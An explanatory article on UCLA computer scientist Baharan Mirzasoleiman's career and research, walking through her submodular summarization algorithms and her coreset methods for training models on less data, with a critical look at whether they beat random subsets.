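# Baharan Mirzasoleiman: career and research, from submodular optimization to robust learning

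## Who is Baharan Mirzasoleiman, and what has her career been?

Baharan Mirzasoleiman is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where she leads the BigML research group. She works on machine learning, in which programs learn tasks from examples, and most of her research concerns which examples a program should learn from. On her website, she says she aims to find rigorous ways "to select the most beneficial data for efficient and robust learning". Efficient learning uses less computing time and energy, and robust learning still produces a good model when some of the data is wrong or someone has tampered with it. She names medical diagnosis and environment sensing among the applications.

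### Training and the choice of data

A dataset is a collection of examples, often with the right answers attached, such as a million photographs each labeled with the animal in it. A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns a photograph into a guess. Training adjusts the parameters until the guesses are good, using a measure of how bad a guess is, called the loss. One common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. If a model gives "cat" a 20% chance on a photograph of a cat, the loss is about 1.61; at 90%, it is about 0.11. Calculus then gives each example's gradient, which is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the loss fastest, together with how fast it rises. The computer averages the gradients, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.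 With n examples, parameters w, loss ℓᵢ on example i and step size η, one step replaces w with w − η · (1/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w). In practice, each step usually averages over a small random batch, because going through the whole dataset every time would take too long.

The choice of data matters because of that average. Every example takes computation, whether or not it changes the result. Ten near-identical photographs of one cat have nearly the same gradient, so using one of them and counting it ten times would have almost the same effect with a tenth of the computation. Rare cases can get lost in the average. If 10 out of 1,000 scans show a tumor, the 990 healthy ones dominate, and a model can reach a low loss by calling nearly everything healthy. A scan labeled with the wrong diagnosis moves the parameters in the wrong direction.

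Mirzasoleiman made this case in *Data-efficient and Robust Learning from Massive Datasets*, a workshop talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). She argued that training on massive data takes expensive machines and a lot of energy, and that in medicine, self-driving cars and fraud detection, the data are so unbalanced and so full of wrong labels that training on all of them does not give a good model. Even very cheap computing would not solve the quality problem, because a faster machine would still learn the wrong labels. In *Efficient and Robust Deep Learning on Large Data*, a March 2023 talk on joint work with Mirzasoleiman, her doctoral student Yu Yang described another danger of large datasets, data poisoning, in which someone deliberately tampers with the training data to make the model err.

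### Education and posts

Mirzasoleiman took her bachelor's degree at the University of Tehran and her master's at Sharif University of Technology, where she worked on how influence and information spread through social networks, according to MIT's 2018 profile *Baharan Mirzasoleiman*. She then went to ETH Zurich for a doctorate with Andreas Krause, which she finished in 2017. Her thesis, listed in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Baharan Mirzasoleiman* entry as *Big Data Summarization Using Submodular Functions*, deals with picking a small, representative subset of a dataset too large for one machine to handle comfortably. This problem is related to spreading information through a social network, because in both cases a choice adds little if it overlaps with earlier ones. Telling news to two close friends with the same acquaintances spreads it little further than telling one of them,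 just as two similar pictures represent a large collection little better than one.

She also had two research internships at Google, in Mountain View in 2016 and in Zurich in 2017. Three honors date from the Zurich years:

- the Google Anita Borg Memorial Scholarship (2014), for women studying computing;
- an Early Postdoctoral Mobility Fellowship from the Swiss National Science Foundation (2016), which pays for young researchers to work abroad after the doctorate;
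- the ETH medal for an outstanding doctoral thesis (2017).

She moved from Zurich to Stanford University as a postdoctoral researcher with Jure Leskovec, a computer scientist best known for his work on networks. In 2018, MIT chose her for Rising Stars, its program for young researchers in electrical engineering and computer science who are pursuing academic careers.

While she was at Stanford, her interest shifted from summarizing data to training models on the summaries. Two papers she wrote with Leskovec and others mark the change. *Selection via Proxy* (2020) is about choosing data for deep learning. *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models* is about coresets, which are small, usually weighted subsets of the data that stand in for the whole in training. The term recurs in much of her later work, including her group's *Adaptive Second Order Coresets for Data-efficient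 Machine Learning* (2022).

Mirzasoleiman joined UCLA's Samueli School of Engineering in 2020 (UCLA Samueli, *UCLA Computer Scientist Receives NSF Funding to Train AI*, 2024). Besides running BigML, she co-directs the AI Technology Center at DataX, a UCLA program (UCLA DataX, *Baharan Mirzasoleiman*).

Mirzasoleiman is probably now an Associate Professor, but this rests on one line of an event notice. CosmicAI's *Hybrid Seminar* notice from November 2026 gives that rank in the line that names the speaker, but lists her as an Assistant Professor in the biography. Her own website and the DataX profile also still listed her as an Assistant Professor in spring 2026, while the engineering school's faculty listing, UCLA Samueli's *Computer Science*, gives no rank. A promotion in the summer of 2026 would explain these differences, since promotions at the University of California normally take effect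 on July 1, six years is an ordinary time to reach one, and speakers often send organizers an old biography. However, the organizers may have got her rank wrong.

### Grants and honors at UCLA

Several of her grants since 2020 have funded versions of the same project, finding the part of a dataset that is worth training on. In May 2022 the Science Hub for Humanity and Artificial Intelligence, a partnership between UCLA and Amazon, funded six of 55 proposed research projects, including hers, "Coresets for Efficient and Robust Machine Learning". According to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA and Amazon Announce Inaugural Recipients of Research Gifts and Amazon Fellowships* (2022), the project aimed to identify the examples that provably contribute most to learning and safely leave out those that are redundant or mislabeled. Mirzasoleiman, in *news*, dates an Amazon Research Award to the same month, which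 is probably this gift under another name. *Adaptive Second Order Coresets for Data-efficient Machine Learning*, which appeared within months, acknowledges the hub's support.

In August 2022 she received a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of basic computer science in the United States. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Science Professor Receives NSF CAREER Award* (2024), about her colleague Aditya Grover winning one two years later, called the award the agency's highest honor for early-career faculty.

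In August 2023, Mirzasoleiman received a Hellman Fellows Award for a more applied project, "The Future of Mental Disorder Detection Using Machine Learning" (University of California, 2024). The topic is closer to her earlier work than the title suggests, because medical data have unbalanced classes and wrong labels, the two problems she had described in her ICML talk.

A grant from the Okawa Research Foundation, which supports work in information and telecommunications, was again for research on her main theme. According to UCLA Computer Science, the grant is meant to make training foundation models more sustainable, chiefly by finding small, high-quality subsets of their training data. Foundation models, such as GPT-4, are large models that serve as a base for many applications. The biography in CosmicAI's seminar notice also mentions an award from Apple.

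Mirzasoleiman's largest publicly recorded funding is $550,000 from the NSF and the Simons Foundation, announced in October 2024. It is her share of a larger grant that set up the NSF-Simons AI Institute for Cosmic Origins (CosmicAI), a five-year effort that the University of Texas at Austin leads with researchers from several other universities. Astronomers now collect more data than they have the resources to process. She told UCLA Samueli that her task is to design algorithms that train foundation models efficiently by extracting the information from this data. One hoped-for use is faster modeling of chemical reactions inside stars. The institute also aims to open astronomical data to more people by building systems that answer scientific questions from it and by training students and early-career researchers.

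Mirzasoleiman's talk at CosmicAI's seminar on November 18, 2026 was about post-training rather than astronomy. In post-training, developers teach a language model already trained on a vast amount of text to follow instructions and to reason in several steps, partly by fine-tuning it on worked answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. According to her abstract, the outcome depends heavily on the quality, diversity and difficulty of the data, and she offered algorithms for choosing the examples that most shape a model's reasoning. She has studied how to choose training data since Stanford, and this work extends that research to a newer kind of model.

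She has also co-organized three workshops on sparsity in neural networks and, in 2023, the second edition of a workshop on adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on models. In 2023 and 2024 she gave keynote talks at workshops of several large conferences, including a workshop on dataset distillation, the construction of small artificial datasets that can replace large real ones. She taught a tutorial, "Foundations of Data-efficient Learning", at ICML in 2024.

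### The BigML group

Yu Yang completed a doctorate at UCLA in 2024, and Mirzasoleiman chaired the dissertation committee. *Data-efficient and Robust Deep Learning from Large Vision and Language Data* (Yang, 2024) covers much of the group's work up to then. One part presents methods that make training more efficient by selecting subsets of the data, both for image models and for fine-tuning language models. Another part covers detecting and dropping poisoned examples during training. The rest concerns spurious correlations, which are features that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. If nearly every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, a model may learn to recognize grass, and will then fail on a cow at the beach. Yang received a doctoral fellowship from Amazon in 2022 and a Dissertation Year Award from UCLA in 2024.

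Siddharth Joshi and Wenhan Yang started in Mirzasoleiman's group as undergraduates and stayed at UCLA for doctorates. Joshi led a large comparison of methods for countering spurious correlations, for which the team trained more than 5,000 models. He later worked on generating training text for models that handle images and language together. Yang has studied why such models give harmful answers more readily than the text-only models inside them.

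Yihao Xue and Dang Nguyen have each led several of the group's recent papers. Xue's are mostly about the reliability of language models, including how to detect invented answers, how to make models refuse harmful requests without reasoning worse, and what happens when a weaker model supervises a stronger one. In April 2024 Xue received a grant from OpenAI's program for research on the safety of very capable AI. Nguyen's work is closer to the group's original theme. One of Nguyen's papers is about selecting data for models that take both images and text. Others are about generating synthetic text or images, and one of these finds that adding synthetic images for only part of a dataset can work better than adding them for all of it. Jiping Li has co-authored papers with both Xue and Nguyen. Mirzasoleiman also publishes with researchers outside the group, including two theoretical papers in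 2026 with Adel Javanmard and Vahab Mirrokni on what kind of data helps a model learn to reason.

The group has sent a good many undergraduates on to research for its size. BigML's member list, which is some years out of date, gives later positions for eight former undergraduates, five of whom went on to doctoral programs. Yuetong Xu went to MIT and Hao Kang to Georgia Tech, while Tian Yu Liu, Joshi and Wenhan Yang stayed at UCLA. Bruce Qu began a master's degree at UCLA. Kyle Whitecross, who graduated from UCLA in 2023, has since entered graduate school too, and lists an April 2024 scholarship for incoming graduate students under *Awards and Honors*. Some of these students took part in the group's research while still undergraduates. Liu is among the collaborators Yu Yang credited in the 2023 talk, and David Davini, another undergraduate, is a co-author of *Adaptive Second Order Coresets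 for Data-efficient Machine Learning*.

Of the eleven master's students on the list, nine took jobs at companies, including Google, Meta, Apple and Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks. Tedi Zaduri began a doctorate at Princeton.

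## What did her doctoral work on submodular optimization achieve?

In her doctoral work, Mirzasoleiman found faster ways to pick representative subsets, and proved how close the results come to the best possible choice. The standard method goes back over the whole dataset before each choice, so it is very slow on millions of items and impractical if they do not fit in one computer's memory. Her thesis, *Big Data Summarization Using Submodular Functions* (2017), offers three remedies: dividing the work among many machines, processing items as they arrive, and making the standard method itself faster. It draws mainly on eight papers, all with her as first author. Amin Karbasi of Yale co-wrote seven of them, and Andreas Krause, her supervisor, co-wrote six.

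### Scoring a summary

Suppose someone wants 50 photographs to represent a collection of 10,000. There are about 10¹³⁵ ways to choose them, far too many to check. Any method also needs a score f(S) for how well a subset S represents the whole. One common way to calculate it is to match every photograph in the collection to the most similar one in S, average the differences between the matched photographs, and subtract that average from a fixed starting value.

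This score and many others like it are submodular, which means that an item adds less to a set the more the set already contains. Formally, f is submodular if, for every set A contained in a set B and every item x outside B,

f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B).

The left side is what x adds to the smaller set, and the right side is what it adds to the larger one. Take three news articles and let f count the topics they cover between them:

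- P covers elections, taxes, trade and health.
- Q covers elections, taxes and sport.
- R covers trade, health and weather.

If A contains only Q, adding R brings three new topics. If B contains Q and P, adding R brings only one, weather, because P already covers trade and health. The inequality holds because 3 ≥ 1.

The standard method is the greedy algorithm. It starts with an empty set and, at each of k steps, adds the item that raises the score most. With k = 2 in the example, it picks P first and then Q or R, covering five topics. The best pair, Q and R, covers six. In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that the greedy algorithm always reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible score if f is submodular, never negative, and never falls when the set grows.

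At any point in the greedy algorithm, adding all k items of the best set would close the gap between the current score and the best one. By submodularity, at least one of those items alone would close at least 1/k of the gap, and the algorithm picks an item at least as good. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller gap in general.

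To choose k of n items, the greedy algorithm evaluates the score about n·k times. Each step depends on the one before, so the work is hard to divide among machines.

### GreeDi: dividing the work among machines

Mirzasoleiman, Karbasi, Krause and Rik Sarkar of the University of Edinburgh presented a distributed version, GreeDi, in 2013, and a longer paper on it appeared in a journal in 2016. In that longer paper, Mirzasoleiman, Karbasi and colleagues (2014), in *Distributed Submodular Maximization*, first explain why two simpler schemes fail. The machines could agree on every choice together, which reproduces greedy exactly but takes k rounds of communication, and k can be in the tens of thousands. Or each of m machines could pick k/m items by itself and pool them, but then many machines may pick near-duplicates. GreeDi needs only two rounds:

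1. Divide the items among the m machines.
2. On each machine, run greedy on its share until it has picked k items.
3. Bring all the picks together on one machine and run greedy on them to choose k.
4. Compare this set with the best single set from step 2, and return the one with the higher score.

Because each machine sends k candidates instead of k/m, the final step can drop duplicates and still have enough left.

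GreeDi's first guarantee was weak. When it chooses k items from data split into m parts, it is guaranteed to reach only (1 − 1/e)/min(m, k) of the best score, which is just under 1% for 64 items and 8,000 parts. Mirzasoleiman and her co-authors later showed that the loss grows only with the square root of min(m, k), which raises the guarantee in this example to roughly 8%, up to a constant factor.

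They also proved a much better bound for data in which every item in the best summary has many others within a distance α, and replacing an item with another at that distance changes the score by at most λα. If the items are divided among the machines at random, some machine very probably receives close substitutes for the whole best summary, and GreeDi reaches (1 − 1/e)(OPT − λαk), where OPT is the best possible score. This explains why GreeDi should do well on dense data, but the condition is hard to meet. For a summary of 64 items and data split into 8,000 parts, each item in the best summary needs about 2.1 million neighbors. Even in a collection of 80 million items, α would have to be fairly large, which weakens the bound.

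Other researchers soon showed that random division was enough without any condition on the data. Barbosa, Ene and colleagues proved in *The Power of Randomization* (2015) that GreeDi then reaches half of greedy's guarantee on average, about 32% of the best score, however many machines there are. The proof depends on how likely greedy is to pick each item of the best summary from a random share of the data. Likely items tend to reach the second round, where greedy can use them. Greedy tends to pass over the others, and adding them to a machine's share would not have changed its picks there, so the first-round sets must already score well compared with those items. At least one of the two rounds therefore always gives a decent result.

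*Randomized Composable Core-sets for Distributed Submodular Maximization* (Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam, 2015) studied random division at the same time and reached 54.5% with a different algorithm. *A New Framework for Distributed Submodular Maximization* (2015) gave a general way to adapt single-machine algorithms to many machines with little loss. *Submodular Optimization in the MapReduce Model* (2018) credits Barbosa and colleagues with a method that comes within any chosen ε of greedy's 63% in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε. GreeDi no longer has the best guarantee, but it remains a standard reference. The survey *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) still presents it as a way to handle large datasets, and *MUSS* (2025) extends this kind of distributed selection by using the natural clusters in the data.

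In experiments, GreeDi did far better than its worst-case bound. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues compared it with the ordinary greedy algorithm on datasets small enough for one machine, including 10,000 pictures from the Tiny Images dataset and 5,875 voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. GreeDi reached about 98% of the greedy algorithm's score in choosing representative pictures and about 97% in choosing informative data points for a statistical model.

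They then ran GreeDi on all 80 million Tiny Images, using ten machines and splitting the pictures into 8,000 parts of 10,000 each. Each part produced 64 candidates in at most 2.5 hours. Comparing every candidate with all 80 million pictures would have been too slow, so they scored candidates using only the pictures in the same part, and used a random sample of 10,000 for the final step. In a second run, they selected 256 of 45.8 million user visits to Yahoo's front page, split into 32 parts that took at most 48 minutes each. In both runs, GreeDi clearly beat simpler distributed methods such as random selection and pooling k/m picks from each part. However, the 97% and 98% figures come from the small datasets, because ordinary greedy was impractical at full size.

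Adding machines also helped only up to a point. The speedup was almost proportional to the number of machines when there were few, but with many, the final greedy step had to go through so many candidates that it took most of the time.

### Stochastic-Greedy: looking at fewer items

GreeDi still runs greedy on every machine, so a faster greedy would speed it up too. A faster version, called lazy greedy, already existed. An item's gain can only shrink as the set grows, so the last gain computed for an item is an upper limit on its current gain. Lazy greedy sorts the items by these limits and recomputes only the top item's gain. If that item stays on top, it must be the best choice, and the rest don't need checking. This often saves a lot of computation, but nobody knows exactly how much in general.

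Mirzasoleiman, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2014), in *Lazier Than Lazy Greedy*, proposed Stochastic-Greedy, a version that takes a known number of evaluations. At each step, it draws a random sample of (n/k)·ln(1/ε) items and adds the best item in the sample. For n = 1,000,000, k = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the sample has about 4,600 items, so the 1,000 steps take about 4.6 million evaluations. Plain greedy takes about a billion, more than 200 times as many. The guarantee falls from 63.2% to 62.2% of the best score and holds on average, not every time. The total number of evaluations, n·ln(1/ε), does not depend on k, so a larger summary takes no more evaluations than a small one.

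Such a small sample is enough because greedy does not need the best item at every step. A sample of s items contains none of the k members of the best summary with probability about e^(−sk/n), which equals ε for the chosen sample size. Otherwise, the item picked is at least as good as a random member of the best summary, and a random member closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap on average. Each step therefore closes at least (1 − ε)/k of the gap on average, and the rest of the proof is the same as for greedy.

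Her co-authors were Karbasi, Krause, Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru of Google and Jan Vondrák of IBM. Badanidiyuru and Vondrák had already published a fast alternative to greedy, which became one of the baselines. On the Parkinson's recordings, 10,000 Tiny Images and a water network with 12,527 possible sensor sites, Stochastic-Greedy scored almost the same as lazy greedy with far fewer evaluations, sometimes without evaluating all of the data. In a test with 50,000 images, the team could not run lazy greedy or Badanidiyuru and Vondrák's method on the full set, so they could show only that Stochastic-Greedy beat lazy greedy run on a random part of it.

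Researchers still build on the sampling idea. *Fast and Private Max-Sum Diversification* (2026) adapts it to a problem where the score is not submodular and the selection must protect private data.

### Summarizing a stream

Sampling still requires stored data. If items arrive too fast to store them all, the computer has to keep or discard each one as it arrives. In 2014, Badanidiyuru, Mirzasoleiman, Karbasi and Krause published a method for doing this, which the thesis discusses as related work.

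The method keeps an item if its gain is above a threshold. A simplified version, in which the best possible score, OPT, is known, shows why this works. The computer keeps every item that adds at least OPT/(2k), until it has k of them. If it finds k items, the total is at least k × OPT/(2k), or half of OPT. If it finds fewer, each item it rejected from the best summary added less than OPT/(2k) when it was considered. By submodularity, those items would add no more at the end, so together they would add less than OPT/2, and the summary must already score at least OPT/2.

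OPT is unknown in practice, but it lies between the score of the best single item and k times that score. The method tries a series of guesses across this range, builds a summary for each in parallel, and returns the best summary. It stores about k·log(k)/ε items, however long the stream is, and guarantees 1/2 − ε of the best possible score in one pass. An earlier method by Krause and Ryan Gomes needed several passes and strong assumptions about the data. In her August 2014 talk, *Streaming Submodular Maximization*, Mirzasoleiman reported practically the same scores as earlier work at about 100 times the speed, on millions of data points.

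In *Submodular Streaming in All Its Glory* (2019), Kazemi, Mitrovic, Karbasi and colleagues later cut the memory to a constant multiple of k and described the 1/2 guarantee as tight. *Beyond 1/2-Approximation for Submodular Maximization on Massive Data Streams* (2018) improved on that guarantee under the extra assumption that items arrive in random order.

### Deleting data on request

A summary of personal data raises another problem, because people may ask for their data to be removed. The European Union's "right to be forgotten" motivated *Deletion-Robust Submodular Maximization* (Mirzasoleiman, Karbasi and Krause, 2017). Making room for spare items in the summary does not solve the problem. Suppose the first article in a stream covers every topic, and each later article covers one. A streaming method keeps the first article and rejects the rest because they add nothing. If the first article's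 author then has it deleted, the summary is empty, even if it had room for more articles.

Their method, Robust-Streaming, runs several copies of a streaming algorithm in a chain. The first copy receives the stream, the second receives whatever the first discards, and so on. When someone deletes an item that a copy has stored, the method shuts down that copy and passes its other items along the chain. The first copy still running has received all the remaining data, though perhaps in a different order, and the streaming guarantee holds for any order. No two copies store the same item, so each deletion shuts down at most one copy, and m + 1 copies are enough to keep the full guarantee after any m deletions.

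The method's weakness is that its memory use grows with the number of copies. Fewer copies may be enough if deletions are random. For a million items, a 20-item summary and a 10% chance that any given item is deleted, 38 copies are enough with 99% probability, compared with about 100,000 if someone chooses the deletions to do the most damage. But the number needed for random deletions grows exponentially with the size of the summary. For a 100-item summary, the formula gives over 170,000 copies, more than the worst-case method needs.

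In their largest test, Mirzasoleiman and colleagues deleted far more data than the theory covers. They used the Yahoo data to train a model that predicts which news articles people click. Trained on all the training data, it scored 65% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. They then chose a summary of 10,000 examples with a chain of five copies, which is guaranteed to withstand only four arbitrary deletions, and deleted 99% of the data at random. A model trained on what remained of the summary did almost as well as the model trained on everything, and better than models trained on random selections or on a larger summary from a single streaming algorithm. This result is encouraging, though the model trained on everything was not very accurate.

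A year later, *Scalable Deletion-Robust Submodular Maximization* (Kazemi, Zadimoghaddam and Karbasi, 2018) presented methods that use memory more efficiently and withstand any number of worst-case deletions.

### Other goals and limits

The thesis also covers summaries with other goals or more complicated limits. DisCover, written with Karbasi, Badanidiyuru and Krause, uses many machines to find the smallest summary that reaches a required score. FastCover, with Morteza Zadimoghaddam and Karbasi, does this for many scores in one run, to make personal recommendations for many users from a mix of public and private data. Fantom, with Badanidiyuru and Karbasi, handles several limits at once, such as a total budget and a maximum number of films per genre, even when adding an item can lower the score.

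## How did she turn data summaries into a way to train models on less data?

At Stanford, Mirzasoleiman found that the method for picking representative photographs can also pick training examples, if it treats examples with similar gradients as similar. She and her students have adapted this idea to deep networks, language models, and models that handle images and text together. These methods cut the amount of data needed, but random subsets of the same size often do nearly as well and take almost no time to choose.

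### CRAIG: matching the full gradient

Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, introduced a method called CRAIG. It looks for a small subset S of the data V, with a weight γⱼ for each chosen example, so that the weighted gradients of S add up to almost the same total as the gradients of the whole dataset. It works in four steps:

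1. Match every example with the chosen example whose gradient is closest. The error in the total can't be larger than the sum of the distances between the matched gradients:

   ‖Σᵢ∈V ∇fᵢ(w) − Σⱼ∈S γⱼ∇fⱼ(w)‖ ≤ Σᵢ∈V minⱼ∈S ‖∇fᵢ(w) − ∇fⱼ(w)‖

2. Estimate those distances. Gradients change during training, but in simple models such as logistic regression, the gradients of two examples with the same label never differ by more than a constant times the distance between the examples themselves. CRAIG can therefore do this step once, before training starts.
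3. Choose S to make the sum of distances small. The reduction in this sum is submodular, so the greedy algorithm works well.
4. Weight each chosen example by the number of examples matched with it.

For example, a model with one parameter might have gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1 on six training examples, which add up to −3. The best two to keep are 1.0 and −2.0, with a weight of 3 each, because 3 × 1.0 + 3 × (−2.0) is also −3. The bound in step 1 allows an error of up to 0.4, but the individual errors cancel out in this case. The greedy algorithm comes close, choosing either 0.9 and −2.0 (a total of −3.3) or −1.9 and 1.0 (−2.7). An unlucky random choice of 0.9 and 1.1 would give +6 and move the parameter in the wrong direction.

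The convergence proofs cover only strongly convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. If the gradients change smoothly, training on the subset S with suitably shrinking steps ends within 2ε/μ of the best parameters, where ε is the largest error in the total gradient and μ is the least curvature of the bowl. This takes about as many passes over S as ordinary training takes over the full dataset V, and each pass is shorter by a factor of |V|/|S|. The proofs do not apply to deep networks because their loss has many dips and ridges.

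Mirzasoleiman and colleagues reported that CRAIG sped up training by up to 6 times for logistic regression and 3 times for deep networks, including the time spent selecting data. On Covtype, a dataset of 581,012 examples, a 10% subset made logistic regression 2.5 to 4.5 times faster, depending on the training algorithm, with the same test error. The largest speedup, 5.6 times, came from a 30% subset of a smaller dataset. The evidence for deep networks is weaker, because that figure comes from a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained to recognize handwritten digits. For ResNet-20, a much deeper image classifier, they showed that CRAIG's subsets gave better accuracy than random ones of the same size, but they plotted accuracy against the amount of data used, not time.

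### CREST: keeping up with a deep network

In a deep network, a coreset soon goes out of date because the gradients change during training. Suppose the network learns the example whose gradient was 1.0, and its gradient falls to 0.1 while its two neighbors stay at 0.9 and 1.1. The three gradients now add up to 2.1, but the coreset's estimate is three times 0.1, or 0.3.

To address this, CRAIG chose a new subset every pass or every few passes, using only the gradient at the network's last layer, which takes little computation. Yang, Kang and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Towards Sustainable Learning*, found that this could still work very badly. With 10% subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, the error grew large after a few training steps. Some examples also had such large weights that the small batches used in training gave erratic gradients. Repeatedly searching the full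 dataset was also slow.

Their method, CREST, draws random samples of about 1% of the data and picks one batch from each to match that sample's gradient. On CIFAR-10, a batch of 128 images represents a sample of 500, so in theory its gradient has about a quarter of the variance of a random batch's. To decide when to choose new batches, CREST fits a quadratic curve to the loss around the current parameters. It keeps using the same batches until the curve's prediction differs too much from the loss on a random sample. It also drops examples the network has already learned.

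CREST is guaranteed to train a deep network to a point where the gradient is almost zero, provided that the error in its batches' gradients stays small compared with the full gradient. That point may not be the lowest point of the loss, but stronger guarantees are rare for deep networks.

In tests on three image datasets and one dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, training with CREST was 1.7 to 2.5 times faster than training on all the data, with a small loss of accuracy. Every method in the comparison ran for a tenth of the usual training steps, so choosing and checking batches must have taken up much of the time saved. CREST's relative error was up to 18.2 percentage points lower than with earlier coreset methods, but at most 2.3 points lower than with random batches. Most of the speedup therefore came from training for fewer steps, and careful selection recovered a little of the lost accuracy.

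Yang and colleagues also looked at which examples CREST picked. Easy examples helped most early in training and harder ones later, but the network never needed the very easiest.

### S2L and CoLM: fine-tuning language models

Computing a gradient for every example takes far too much compute with a large language model, so Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, used a small model to choose the training data. They fine-tuned a model with 70 million parameters and recorded its loss on each example at regular intervals. One math problem might have losses of 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and another 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7. S2L groups examples with similar loss histories and draws the same number from each group, or the whole group if it is too small. To choose 30 examples from groups of 4, 20 and 100, it takes 4, 13 and 13, so rare kinds of problem stay in the training data. The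 team proved that examples with similar histories on the small model have similar gradients on the large one, if the two models learn the examples in similar ways and the loss doesn't curve too sharply.

On MathInstruct, a collection of 262,040 math problems with worked answers, training on 11% of the examples, chosen by S2L, matched the results of training on all of them. This saved no training time, because the model took the same number of steps and saw each example more often. In a separate test, S2L used half the data and halved the training time. Phi-3-mini then averaged 65.4% across six math tests, compared with 65.2% when trained on all the data, while Llama-2-7B averaged 48.2%, compared with 50.4%. S2L also worked well for summarizing radiology reports. It was tested only on math and medicine, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

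CoLM, from Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mini-batch Coresets for Memory-efficient Language Model Training on Data Mixtures*, saves memory instead of data. Larger batches give steadier gradients, but they fill up a graphics processor's memory. CoLM draws a large random batch and trains on a smaller one that imitates it. Plain gradient matching fails here for three reasons, and CoLM has a fix for each:

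- Language data come from very unequal sources. In MathInstruct, the largest source is almost 300 times the size of the smallest. A batch contains too few examples from a small source for any of them to be a reliable representative, so CoLM keeps them all and selects only among the large sources.
- Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, rescales every component of the gradient by its past size. CoLM matches the rescaled gradients.
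- The gradients have so many components that distances between them mean little. CoLM estimates the gradient of one part of the last layer from small random changes to its parameters, and keeps under 1% of the components.

Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, averaged 56.6% on the math tests when trained with CoLM's batches of 64, compared with 50.1% for random batches of 64, 52.6% for 128 and 55.3% for 256. CoLM used 45% less memory than random batches of 256 and was 2.7 times as fast, including the time spent selecting examples. The often-quoted halving of memory applies to very large batches, when CoLM trains on 1,024 examples instead of 2,048. About half of the gain over random batches of 64 came from keeping every example from the small sources, which is a much simpler idea than matching gradients.

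### Work since 2025: images with text, and data for reasoning

In *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Vision Language Models via Cross Modal Alignment Trajectories*, Naharas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended the S2L approach to models that answer questions about images. Their method, XMAS, replaces the loss with a measure of attention, the mechanism by which each word draws on different parts of the image. They proved, for a simplified one-layer model, that examples with similar attention patterns have similar gradients. XMAS fine-tunes a 2-billion-parameter model and reduces each example's attention pattern to one number at each of seven points in training. It then sorts the examples into 1,000 groups by how that number changes and selects equally from the groups, preferring examples whose number fluctuates least.

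The 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.5 kept its full average performance on ten tests when XMAS removed half of one training set, LLaVA-665k, or 85% of another, Vision-Flan. On LLaVA-665k, selection and training together still took 84% as long as training on all the data. Since training on half the data should take about half as long, selection must have taken about a third as long as a full training run. Selection only has to be done once if several models train on the same subset.

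Mirzasoleiman's theoretical work with Adel Javanmard and Vahab Mirrokni has a different aim. CRAIG and its successors try to get the same result as the full dataset from less data, while *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026) is about which data are best at each stage of training, and when more data do harm. The three authors analyzed a simple problem in which a model sees pairs of inputs and outputs and has to work out the linear rule that connects them. They reached these conclusions:

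- In pretraining, balanced data can give a model hidden abilities that later training brings out.
- Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers goes best with a small set of examples that the pretrained model finds hard. Too many examples can dilute what the model learned in pretraining.
- Reinforcement learning needs a lot of data that are not too hard for the pretrained model.

The last difference may be because a worked answer can teach a model something it can't yet do, while a reward is useful only if the model sometimes succeeds.

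The team also ran experiments on artificial data with GPT-2, a small, old language model. Training with longer chains of reasoning made little difference when the model learned from worked answers, but made results worse when the feedback covered only the final answer. These experiments support the theory, but their setup is much simpler than that of current reasoning models, so the theory's advice on choosing data still needs testing at scale. Mirzasoleiman's November 2026 talk was about putting this advice into practice. According to the abstract in CosmicAI's notice, her selection algorithms build on this kind of theory and greatly reduce the cost of creating the data.

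### Does careful selection beat a random subset?

CRAIG is probably not worth the time it takes to select data for deep networks. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, compared 11 methods on four image datasets, counting the time for both selection and training. For each of two datasets, they set eight time budgets and let every method use its best combination of subset size and training length. The winner in all 16 comparisons was a simple strategy: a random subset with equal numbers from each class, a fresh random subset for every pass, or training on all the data for fewer passes.

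CRAIG won none of them, even though Liu and Han counted its selection time as zero. In a separate comparison at equal subset sizes on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 images, CRAIG came last of the 11 methods with the standard network. Its average rank was 10.6, compared with 3.6 for random selection. It did better with another type of network, but still worse than random selection.

Even a method that chooses good examples may take too long to be worth using. Herding, which picks examples whose average matches that of the whole class, beat random selection by 3.9 points with 10% of Tiny ImageNet, but took 2.65 times as long. Random selection would need only about 14% of the data to match that result, and the time Herding spent on selection would be enough to train on 30%. Choosing a smaller subset hardly reduces selection time, because Herding spends at least 95% of it scanning the full dataset.

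The comparison was somewhat unfair to CRAIG. Liu and Han chose one subset for the whole of training, whereas Mirzasoleiman and her co-authors chose a new one at least every five passes for ResNet-20. Liu and Han also found that DeepCore, a popular library for such comparisons, had been ignoring CRAIG's weights. They corrected this in their own runs, but earlier tests of CRAIG with DeepCore are unreliable too. However, CRAIG still did poorly in the CREST experiments, even with new subsets chosen before every pass.

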